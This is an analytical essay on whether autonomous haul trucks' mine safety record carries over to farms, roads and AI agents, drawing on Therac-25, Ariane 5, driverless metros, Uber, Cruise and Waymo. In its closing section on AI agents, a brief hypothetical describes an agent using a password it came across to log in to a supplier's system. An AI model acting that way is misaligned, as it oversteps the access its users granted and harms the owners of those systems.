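Mines have production targets too, and a controller who slows every truck in the rain moves less ore that day. Automation may also increase the pace for people still working alongside the trucks, such as excavator operators. The 97% fall in injuries at Jimblebar does not measure this, because the researchers counted only incidents involving trucks.

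### Who pays for an accident

An owner is more likely to choose a safe pace if it has to pay for the injuries. Suppose that speeding up an operation would earn its owner $1 million and cause injuries that cost everyone affected a total of $1.5 million. An owner who had to pay 80% of that cost would lose $200,000 by speeding up, while an owner with the same control over the site who had to pay only 40% would gain $400,000.

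In Washington state, high injury rates at Amazon's warehouses raised workers' compensation premiums for the whole warehouse industry, according to testimony published by House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats. So other companies were paying for injuries on sites they did not control. In 2020 the state put fulfilment centres in a separate category and assigned the increased costs to them, with strong support from the rest of the industry. At the time, Amazon's warehouse in DuPont reported 23.9 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers, the highest rate of any Amazon warehouse in the federal data.

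A mining company pays for more of what goes wrong. It usually owns the truck, the damaged road and the ore that can't be mined while an investigator has the site closed. Staff at Jimblebar filed some driverless truck incidents under "financial" impact, which shows that the mine was losing money even when nobody was hurt. The company therefore has a reason to fix a truck that keeps leaving its lane before someone is injured. This incentive is imperfect because insurance spreads some of the cost and compensation never fully makes up for an injury.

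The people near the trucks have also accepted the site's rules. They have been trained, they know that autonomous trucks are operating, and the mine pays them or their employer for the work. Their acceptance is only partly voluntary, since a worker who dislikes the rules may have to find another job. Unions can still contest the rules, as the mining union did after the Goonyella collision.

Farmers perhaps have the strongest reason to be careful, because the people near the tractor are often their own family, but they usually lack the staff and equipment to take the necessary precautions. A walker on a footpath beside the field does not have a mine worker's training, does not profit from the harvest, and may not know that the tractor has no driver.

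## Whether a good record carries over to a new setting

A company that wants to run a driverless machine beside a public footpath may point to eighteen years of haul trucks as evidence that its machine will be safe. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Autonomous trucks have worked for a long time and hurt very few people.
2. They are safe because of the autonomy, meaning their sensors, software and brakes.
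3. The new setting resembles a mine in everything that matters to safety.
4. So the company can expect similar safety in the new setting.

Sceptics accept the record but explain it differently:

1. Autonomous trucks have worked for a long time and hurt very few people.
2. They are safe because of the site, meaning its narrow operating domain, its segregation and its owner's control.
3. The new setting lacks these conditions.
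4. So the record gives little reason to expect similar safety there.

The sceptics conclude that people need other evidence before they trust the machine, not that it will be dangerous. Railway staff have a similar problem. In interviews for *Insights from Railway Professionals* (2025), drivers and developers tended to call a line safe once it had run for a long time with few casualties, but that test can't be applied to a line that hasn't opened yet.

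### How long the record really is

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, apply the rule of three to software that runs continuously. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, they replace the 3 with about 4.6. If 1,000 trucks each ran 6,000 hours in a year without a hazardous failure, we could be 95% confident that the rate of such failures was below one in 2 million hours.

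Mine operators cannot make that claim, because their trucks do have hazardous failures. Injuries are rare, but they depend on the site as well as the machine.

The calculation also assumes that someone detects every failure and that the software stays the same. Caterpillar's trucks used to stop for dust and now drive through it. The long haulage record therefore covers many versions of the technology, and the newest may have run for only a short time.

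### Whether the machine deserves the credit

The effects of better driving and segregation multiply, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the drop in injuries. To take invented numbers, if automation cuts hazardous failures to a tenth and segregation cuts the chance of someone being in the machine's path to a hundredth, together they cut injuries to a thousandth. Without segregation, the machine would still cause only a tenth as many injuries as human drivers did, but that would be a hundred times as many as in its record with segregation.

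The machine itself is almost certainly part of the reason for a good record. At Jimblebar, driverless trucks hit other machines much less often per hour than manual trucks at the same mine. It is harder to know how the driverless trucks would do without the site's safeguards, because safeguards can hide a fault for years.

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. At least three of them died as a result. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how AECL had reused software from two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. The Therac-20 also had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented the beam from firing with dangerous settings. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its 1983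 safety analysis excluded any remaining software errors, on the grounds that extensive testing, some of it in the field, had already reduced them.

Operators at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, triggered one of those errors by typing quickly. If an operator selected X-rays by mistake and switched to electrons within about eight seconds, the software could miss the change while it was setting the machine's magnets. The beam could then fire at X-ray strength without the parts that normally weaken and spread it.

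After two accidents at Tyler in 1986, a physicist in Chicago found the same software fault in the Therac-20. Students there had been blowing the machine's fuses by entering unusual sequences of commands. On that model the fault was only a nuisance, because hardware interlocks stopped the beam. The Therac-20's good record was therefore a result of the software and the interlocks together, but AECL had treated it as evidence about the software alone.

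A company that moved haul trucks out of a mine could make the same mistake with segregation, but it would have less excuse. Nobody treated the blown fuses as a safety warning, whereas mine operators log many of the errors that their sites make harmless, such as trucks leaving their lanes. Anyone judging the truck apart from the mine should count those errors instead of injuries.

### Proven in use

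The formal version of the optimistic argument, which engineers call "proven in use", is that equipment is safe enough because it has already run safely under similar conditions. IEC 61508, the main international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, allows such arguments if they meet certain requirements.

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), a guide from an industry body, calls these requirements "very demanding". The user needs a formal system for recording failures that separates dangerous ones from safe ones, a record of the hours in use, and a history of changes to the device's built-in software. The user also needs evidence that the new application is "clearly comparable". Omron, which makes industrial control equipment, says that further analysis and testing are needed if the earlier conditions of use differ in any way from the new ones. Even a system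 with a good history must still follow the standard's rules on how to behave when it detects a fault.

A maker of autonomous trucks could probably supply the operating hours, but it would struggle to show that a street or a farm is clearly comparable to a mine.

People rely on very long records. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, a post to a safety mailing list, recalls a company that wanted to put its software into new American nuclear reactors and argued that the software had run for four or five decades without a failure. Loebl had to find grounds for accepting or rejecting that argument.

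The standard's wording may be too weak to settle such cases. Ladkin (2013) criticises the 2010 edition in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* for requiring only a "sufficiently similar" specified use. A draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds definitions related to artificial intelligence.

Ladkin bases the objection on a hypothetical example. About 100 temperature sensors of the same type have run for half a million hours without a dangerous failure, in plants where the air is normally around 100°C. When the temperature occasionally jumps to 500°C, staff shut the plant down and inspect the sensor before restarting the plant. The supplier replaces a discontinued chip with a compatible one and sells the sensor to a new plant, where temperatures reach 500°C for a few hours every day. An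 assessor accepts the two uses as sufficiently similar because both are within the sensor's specification.

In the new plant, the sensor fails about once every two weeks. The new chips raise more errors in the heat, sometimes four at once. The software only has enough memory to record four simultaneous errors twice, so it crashes the third time. This never happened in the old plants because each shutdown restarted the software.

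Half a million hours without a failure would normally support, with 95% confidence, a rate below one failure in about 170,000 hours. The sensor's actual failure rate is about 500 times that limit. Both the chip and the plant changed in this example, so we can't tell how much each contributed. But the example shows that equipment can depend on a routine at the old site that nobody had thought of as a safety measure.

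### The same machine in a different mix of situations

The sensor met the same kinds of heat in both plants, but far more often in the new one. The mix of situations that a system meets in use, and how often it meets each, is its operational profile. If a machine spends a fraction w of its hours in each situation and fails at a rate r there, its overall failure rate is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The table applies this sum to one unchanged machine in two settings. All the numbers are invented.

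| Situation | Hazardous failures per million hours in that situation | Share of hours in the mine | Share of hours in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road with nobody near | 2 | 90% | 60% |
| Wet road | 20 | 9% | 30% |
| Vehicle pulls out ahead | 40 | 1% | 9% |
| Child runs across | Unknown | 0% | 1% |
| Overall rate | | 4 | 10.8, plus 1% of the unknown rate |

The three familiar situations alone raise the failure rate from 4 to 10.8 per million hours, although the machine has not changed. An engineer who knew the failure rate in each situation and the new mix of situations could have predicted this, but not from the mine's overall rate of 4, which averages those rates together.

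The mine's record is consistent with very different failure rates when a child runs across. If the machine fails 100 times per million hours in which children run across, its overall rate is 11.8. If it fails 10,000 times, the overall rate is 110.8, nearly 28 times the mine's. By the rule of three, a machine that has spent 100,000 hours in a situation without failing probably fails fewer than 30 times per million such hours. If it has spent no hours in that situation, its record sets no upper limit on the failure rate there, however long it has run in other situations.

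Reweighting a record to match the conditions of a new setting can also lower the expected failure rate. A truck moved from a wet mine to a dry one would probably fail less often, and a field with few vehicles may be easier than a busy pit.

Engineers may not know which hazards are missing from their list. In *AI in Open Worlds*, Dietterich (2024) describes how designers usually work: they define the task and its operational design domain (ODD), list the known hazards, and leave a margin of safety around each. The resulting system is often "robust yet fragile", because it copes with the listed hazards but may fail when something new appears. One of his examples is the Onewheel, a one-wheeled electric board that the designers of an automated car might not have anticipated.

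### How similar is similar enough

Ladkin and Littlewood say that a good record carries over only if the mix of inputs is identical in the old and new uses. Their example is software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If the new setting occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there, even though its other inputs match the old ones exactly.

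Comparing the inputs can also miss a dependence that nobody knows about. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

Identical conditions are a sensible requirement for copying a failure rate from one place to another. If the conditions differ, someone has to work out whether the differences matter. But requiring identical conditions before using a record at all would rule out almost every record, because even a single mine's weather and roads change from year to year. It would also mean that a good record at one iron ore mine is no evidence about another with the same trucks, owner and rules, which is hard to believe.

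The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket shows how software with a good record can fail in a new setting. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute into its flight. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of the inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, traces the accident to software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in flight, so the number became too large for the format.

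The guidance unit treated this as a hardware fault and shut down. The backup unit had done the same a fraction of a second earlier, because it ran the same software. The main computer then interpreted a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The calculation that caused the failure served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

The engineers had been right that the number would stay within range on Ariane 4. To save computing capacity, they had protected only some similar calculations against overflow. More Ariane 4 flights would not have exposed the error, because none would have followed Ariane 5's path.

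Notes in Loebl's post, which he says are not his own work, describe the software as having performed "exactly as specified", but the specification had omitted the new rocket's flight path. The board thought that testing the guidance system with simulated Ariane 5 flight data could have revealed the problem, so an optimist can fairly argue that engineers could have found the fault without waiting for a new flight record.

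### What old evidence is worth

Safe operation in the new setting is better evidence, but it takes time to collect. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows how an operator can build it up by starting with a few machines and adding more if nothing goes wrong. At each stage, the operator calculates the chance of an accident over a stated amount of future work. The confidence horizon is how much more work the machines can do before that chance exceeds an agreed limit.

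A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the idea. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a machine can never cause a serious accident in a particular setting. If it can, it does so with some unknown chance q in each shift. After n shifts without an accident, the chance of at least one in the next m shifts is

0.1(1 − q)ⁿ[1 − (1 − q)ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − q)ⁿ]

Nobody knows q, so a cautious assessor uses the value that gives the highest chance of an accident. After 1,000 safe shifts, that chance is at most about 0.4% over the next 100 shifts, 2.6% over the next 1,000, and 7.3% over the next 10,000. If the limit is 1%, the horizon is about 290 more shifts after 1,000 safe ones, and about 2,900 after 10,000. Ten machines work 290 shifts in the time one machine works 29, so an operator that expands too quickly reaches its horizon too soon.

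The calculation assumes that future work shifts will involve the same mix of situations as past ones. Bishop and colleagues count heavy trucks in open-pit mines among the easy cases for this method, because a few vehicles do well-understood jobs in a protected place. They put driverless cars sold to millions of ordinary buyers at the opposite extreme.

If the setting changes, the operator doesn't necessarily have to start from zero. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much an old record can still contribute. In their numerical example, a driverless car stays in one city while winter turns to summer. An assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, since 9% of summer scenarios are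 adverse, against 14% in winter. The assessor wants to establish that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios.

In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones. If the car has already completed 200 summer scenarios, the winter record raises the assessor's confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. More winter driving would add little, because the remaining doubt is about whether the two seasons are comparable.

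That is a favourable case, because the car and the streets are the same and the season is easier. Few assessors would be 90% confident that a public footpath is no worse for a haul truck's software than a mine. Without that confidence, the mine's record would be much weaker evidence.

Even a small doubt about the comparison can dominate the result. Strigini (2025) gives an example in workshop slides. An argument that is 90% likely to be right puts the chance of a mishap at one in 10 million per mission. If the argument is wrong, the chance is one in 100. The overall chance is then

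0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

or about one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt. Such doubts are reasonable even after careful checks. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where safety assessments made in advance were badly wrong.

Someone who is 90% sure that autonomous haul trucks are safe because of the machine should pay most attention to the possibility that they are safe because of the site. Strigini thinks that closely monitored operation without surprises can justifiably reduce this kind of doubt. To reduce doubt about a new setting, the monitored operation has to take place in that setting.

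### Transferring a method instead of a rate

Optimists can concede that the mines' injury rate does not transfer and still argue that much else does. Mines have produced components, engineering methods, ways of supervising machines and lessons from incidents that other operators could use. A method that reduces failures in mines may also reduce them in places where the injury rate would be quite different.

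In OpenAutonomy's *From Highways to Haul Roads*, Adityaveer Raswan makes this case from experience. He worked on robotaxis at Waymo and driverless lorries at Waabi before moving to Agtonomy, which develops autonomous farm machines. He says all these vehicles go through the same steps: they perceive their surroundings, predict what others will do, plan a path and follow it. Lessons from one kind of vehicle regularly solve problems that engineers working on another have not met yet.

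Raswan has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since his employer is trying to bring such technology to farms. His career also went from busy roads to quieter fields. He thinks conventional planning software, without machine learning, can handle 99% or even 99.9% of operation in a mine, because the other vehicles are known and follow strict traffic plans. Developers have turned to machine learning for city streets because people there are unpredictable. His account supports moving methods from roads to mines more than from mines to roads, and it suggests that the task is manageable largely because of the site.

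Components are easier to transfer than whole machines because they do narrower jobs. A lidar unit measures distance in an orchard much as it does in a pit, though leaves and dust may affect it differently. Software that decides which objects to stop for depends much more on which objects are likely to be there. Ladkin's sensor also had a narrow job, so a narrow job doesn't guarantee that a component will transfer.

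Engineering methods may carry over to new settings better than a good record does. Devitt and colleagues describe guidance from the Global Mining Guidelines Group, an industry body, that divides an autonomous operation into layers and applies established safety engineering to it. They think this approach could be used for many other kinds of robot. Their chapter is part of a roadmap meant to help Australia's robotics industry grow, so they have a reason to be optimistic. But they acknowledge that robots are often safe because people keep them in protected spaces, such as the netted areas where engineers test drones.

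Western civil aviation regulators check that the developers of an aircraft's software followed good practice, but do not require statistical proof that the software is safe enough, according to Bishop and colleagues. Britain's nuclear regulator wants both good practice and independent checks, including statistical testing, which Bishop and colleagues consider more realistic. A company that had only borrowed the mines' methods would meet the nuclear standard for good practice but would still lack the independent checks.

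Supervision transfers less completely, because it needs a reliable signal and a supervisor who responds in time.

Lessons from incidents are probably the easiest to reuse, because they do not depend on how often the incident happens. For example, the rule that someone must suspend a stopped truck before anyone boards it is just as useful to a farmer walking up to a stopped tractor.

A new setting will also have its own incidents, which operators have to recognise. Dietterich describes a car that must stay two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way, so the car stays two metres away and records no problem. An investigator should ask what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. In a mine, trained drivers who keep clear of the trucks may be preventing many collisions that never appear in the record. Those collisions could happen if a company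 used the same truck and software where nobody nearby had that training.

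## Driverless metros and cars as tests

Autonomous haul trucks operate in a narrow domain, in segregated areas, and on sites their owners control. Because all three conditions are present, the trucks' record cannot show which of them they could do without. Driverless metros and taxis combine these conditions differently.

| | Operating domain | Segregation | Who controls the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
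| Haul trucks | Mapped private roads, open to the weather | Partial | The mine |
| Driverless metros | Fixed track | Nearly complete | The metro operator |
| Driverless taxis | Mapped public streets | None | Road authorities, police and everyone else on the road |

### Metros

Kobe in Japan opened the first fully automated urban railway in 1981, and Lille in France followed in 1983. Paris opened its driverless Line 14 in 1998 and had converted Line 1, its oldest, by the end of 2012. Dozens of cities now have such lines.

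A metro operator owns the track, the stations and the trains. Its signalling keeps a clear stretch of track ahead of each train, and Hitachi borrowed this method for its haul trucks. In Lille, doors along the platform edge keep passengers away from moving trains. Vancouver's driverless line, which opened at the end of 1985, has no platform doors and relies on sensors that stop the trains when something falls onto the track at a station.

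Driverless metros have a good safety record, although nobody seems to publish a worldwide injury rate. In 1993, a driverless train in Osaka failed to stop at a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than 200 people. In 2019, a train in Yokohama left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen. Segregation could not protect these people because they were on board. It does protect people outside the train, but not perfectly. In 2022, a passenger in Shanghai died after platform doors on a driverless line trapped her.

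The metros' success was very little guide to how driverless cars would do on roads. The first driverless taxi service open to the public started in 2020 in Phoenix, Arizona, 39 years after the Kobe line. By then, it was clear from repeated experience with metros that a computer could start, stop and space trains safely. But metro tracks have no cyclists or pedestrians, so that experience didn't show whether a computer could recognise a cyclist or guess when a pedestrian would step off the kerb.

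Trams suggest that separation from other traffic explains much of why metros became driverless before cars. A tram runs on rails, like a metro train, and its operator usually owns the vehicles and sets the routes. But trams share the street with other people, and nearly all of them still have drivers. Someone in 1981 who expected driverless cars eventually would have been right, but could not have learned from the metros how long they would take or what technology they would need.

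### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify her correctly, and Uber had disabled emergency braking in autonomous mode, according to OpenAutonomy's *Safety Lessons from Billions of Autonomous Miles*. Uber was relying on an employee in the driver's seat to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. Few people can stay alert enough to react within seconds when a machine that nearly always works fails.

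In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Pulling over usually lowers the risk after a collision, but the car had not detected that she was underneath it.

Cruise's first reports to the federal regulator left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise ended driverless operations the same month. Regulators rely heavily on companies' accounts of their crashes, so a company that leaves out the worst part of a crash gives them reason to doubt its other reports.

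### How Waymo widened its domain

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and started on a small scale in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers.

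Waymo also expands in stages within each city. It arrived in Denver in September 2025, and its employees drove the cars at first while it mapped the city. By August 2026 the cars were driving empty, and Waymo planned to take passengers before the end of the year (Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*).

Waymo's mileage without a human driver grew slowly at first and then quickly. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the IIHS announcement, cites Waymo's figures. In Phoenix, mileage rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco, it rose from 70,000 to 13.5 million in two years, so Waymo presumably treated its experience in Phoenix as some evidence about San Francisco.

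A Waymo car can request help from a person when it meets a situation it cannot handle. In remote assistance, the person gives advice while the car's software keeps driving, whereas in remote driving the person steers and brakes. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither method fully solves the problem of a car outside its operational design domain (ODD).

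In their example, a car reaches a construction site that its software cannot handle, and a remote operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the car is somewhere its engineers never designed it to stop safely. It might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still bring itself to a low-risk stop without the operator.

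Remote staff can also make mistakes. In January 2026, a Waymo car that had stopped behind a school bus drove on after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an article on a news aggregator. The article also says that Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, holding up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes, and that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars. Stalling is a more serious problem for a taxi, which can block an ambulance, than for a haul truck, which mainly costs its owner money when it stops.

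### Waymo's injury record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with what it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Waymo (per million miles) | Human benchmark (per million miles) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
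| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row implies about three serious crashes, against about 58 for human drivers. A peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers had found similar improvements over 56.7 million miles. When Waymo announced the paper in May 2025, it reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections.

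The company built its human benchmark from police records for the same cities. It left out freeways and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

The weighting by area probably matters more. The benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are close, at 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo reports a larger improvement in San Francisco (90%, against 71% in Phoenix) entirely because the benchmark is higher there. The higher benchmark may be fair, since crowded streets are more dangerous, but the result depends on how well Waymo estimated that danger.

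Teoh and colleagues provide the best independent check. They read reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same urban areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

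Their benchmark is much less favourable to Waymo in San Francisco. They estimate the human rate there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate, partly because they used the whole urban area and did not correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's injury rate was still about 76% lower than that. Its rate for all reportable crashes was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two such crashes.

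Injuries fell partly because fewer people were exposed to crashes. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody on board. Removing drivers from haul trucks reduces injuries in the same way.

Other evidence is less independent than it seems. OpenAutonomy says the reinsurer Swiss Re independently validated a 92% reduction in bodily injury claims over 25 million miles, but Quartz (2026) describes the research as a collaboration. Even Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, because companies do not have to report their mileage and Waymo's competitors publish little or nothing.

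Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics also object to the human benchmark. It includes old cars and distracted drivers, so they say the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. A benchmark of alert drivers in new cars would probably narrow the gap but is unlikely to close it. Waymo's largest gain is at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404, and automatic braking generally helps less with crossing traffic than with a car directly ahead.

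Deaths are still too rare to support firm conclusions. Westword counted three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars as of August 2026, none considered Waymo's fault. In two, human drivers or riders ran into the back of an empty Waymo. In the third, in Dallas, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw him against an empty Waymo.

The first two happened before the end of June 2026. The human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in about 22 fatal crashes per billion miles, or about six per 271 million miles. At that rate, two or fewer would occur over that distance about 6% of the time, so Waymo's lower number could still be due to chance.

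### School buses and closed lanes

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations that plays down unusual cases, according to Infobae. Waymo's recalls give his argument some support, because in most of them the cars repeatedly mishandled a situation that is rare on the road overall.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, but Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo updated its software and announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025.

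In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents came after it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

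Freeways are a better test of staged expansion, because Waymo added them only after years on city streets. It began offering driverless freeway rides in California in November 2025 and paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones. It recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July (Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*).

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had entered the same closed construction zone on Route 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already taken corrective action for similar incidents in May.

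Waymo then suspended all freeway driving, which it had allowed in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It was still working on the remedy for closed lanes (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo says nobody was hurt in the closed lanes.

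These failures show a disadvantage of not owning the road. A mine that closes a haul road can remove it from every truck's map, but when a highway agency closes a lane with cones at short notice, Waymo's cars have to detect the cones. A software fault is also likely to recur in every car that encounters the same scene, which may be why three cars entered one closure.

Waymo's good injury record was little help in predicting this, because its benchmark for human drivers leaves out freeways, and Teoh and colleagues' data end before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public.

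### Developers who moved to quarries

Some developers gave up on public roads, at least for a time. Anthony Levandowski, who helped start Google's self-driving project, founded Pronto in 2018 to automate lorries on highways, but the company later turned to dump trucks in quarries. By 2022, he was saying that the industry had spent enormous sums on driverless cars and delivered very little, whereas the technology could already haul rock around a closed site. Adityaveer Raswan, who went from robotaxis to farm machines, also describes closed sites as easier.

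Nordqvist says an autonomous vehicle can be commercially useful without handling every driving situation if the problems are limited, the routes are controlled and the savings are measurable.

People who sell quarry trucks have an interest in saying this, but they also staked their companies on it. Their moves are good evidence that a closed site saves a lot of engineering, but only weak evidence that the technology can't handle roads, because Levandowski was complaining at about the time Waymo opened in San Francisco. Waymo has since driven more than 200 million miles.

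### What replaced the missing conditions

Autonomous cars on city streets can meet the standard of injuring fewer people than human drivers do, without being segregated from other traffic and without an owner who controls the site. A stricter standard might still require segregation and site control. Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes over their 271 million miles, and although they did not cause most of them, a metro operator would not accept a similar rate on its trains.

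Waymo uses software to recognise other road users and predict what they will do, instead of keeping its cars separate from them. Traffic control decides which autonomous truck goes first at a mine junction, whereas a Waymo car at a city junction has to work out who goes first from how other road users behave.

Waymo partly replaced control of the site with control of the fleet. It operates the cars itself, so it can change their software and take them all off the freeways at once. A manufacturer that sold driverless cars to private buyers would find this harder.

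Waymo's cars still operate in a restricted domain, driving only in areas the company has mapped. When the cars repeatedly fail at something, Waymo often shrinks the domain while it looks for a fix. It did so on freeways, and in May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

Without the other two conditions, driverless cars have needed a lot of testing. Waymo's project took 11 years to reach its first public driverless service, and its death rate is still uncertain after hundreds of millions of miles. OpenAutonomy argues that a mine needs much less testing because engineers can list more completely the situations that arise there. The public also bears some of the risk of testing on roads. The construction workers on Route 101 had not agreed to work near driverless cars, and nobody had trained them to do so.

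Mining experience seems to have contributed little to road safety. Neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS study relies on the haul trucks' record. In the clearest case of borrowing, mining drew on work on driverless cars. Caterpillar sponsored the Carnegie Mellon car that won the 2007 Urban Challenge, a US government competition for driverless cars in a mock city, and then worked with the university on autonomous haul trucks.

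OpenAutonomy recommends that mines borrow more from the driverless car industry, specifically public crash reporting and the safety case, a structured argument that backs each safety claim with evidence. UL 4600, a standard from that industry, requires a safety case and also covers mining vehicles. Some lessons may have passed from mines to roads without being published, since engineers change jobs and suppliers sell sensors to both industries.

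## How AI agents differ from machines on a site

A driverless taxi operates without the fences that surround a mine, but like a haul truck it can only steer, accelerate and brake, in one place at a time. An AI agent with a web browser, a code interpreter and the passwords to its user's accounts can act in far more ways. In one afternoon it might read a contract, write a program, pay a supplier and delete a folder.

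*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an AI agent as a loop. The AI model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step with a tool, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next one. A haul truck also runs a loop, in which it compares its measured position with the mapped route and makes small corrections to its steering. The agent's loop is less restricted, because it can take in any text and issue any command that its tools accept.

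### Tasks in ordinary language

A truck is told to drive to a place on a map, and software can check whether it has arrived. An agent may be told to "find out why these invoices don't match and fix it". The person who wrote that never imagined the agent logging in to the supplier's system with a password it came across, so the instruction doesn't rule it out. A human bookkeeper would know not to do this without being told, but Paul Cragg of NormCyber says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent "doesn't reliably understand the boundaries a human employee would take for granted".

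Open-ended work is also harder to check. Reid and colleagues think agents do well at software engineering because errors show up quickly. Legal work, by contrast, needs a qualified person to check it. In a long plan, early mistakes also compound. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the agent never corrects itself, a 100-step plan has only about a 37% chance of being right throughout. Agents do correct some of their mistakes, because the result of each step is fed back to them, but only when a result reveals the mistake.

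### Actions in other people's systems

When a haul truck causes damage, it is mostly to the mine's own property, whereas an agent routinely works in systems that belong to banks, shops, suppliers and strangers.

Reid and colleagues sort groups of interacting agents by who governs them, and their scheme works equally well for a single agent. In the most controlled setting, one organisation governs every agent and can change any of them. In a shared setting, several organisations accept common rules. In an open environment, agents work through public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole. As an organisation moves towards the open end, other parties hold more of the controls.

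Mines are at the controlled end of the range of places where autonomous systems work. Waymo's taxis are somewhere in the middle, because nobody owns all the traffic but everyone is subject to the same traffic laws. A pedestrian can also see a car coming, whereas an organisation may not notice that somebody else's agent is in its systems.

### Text that redirects the agent

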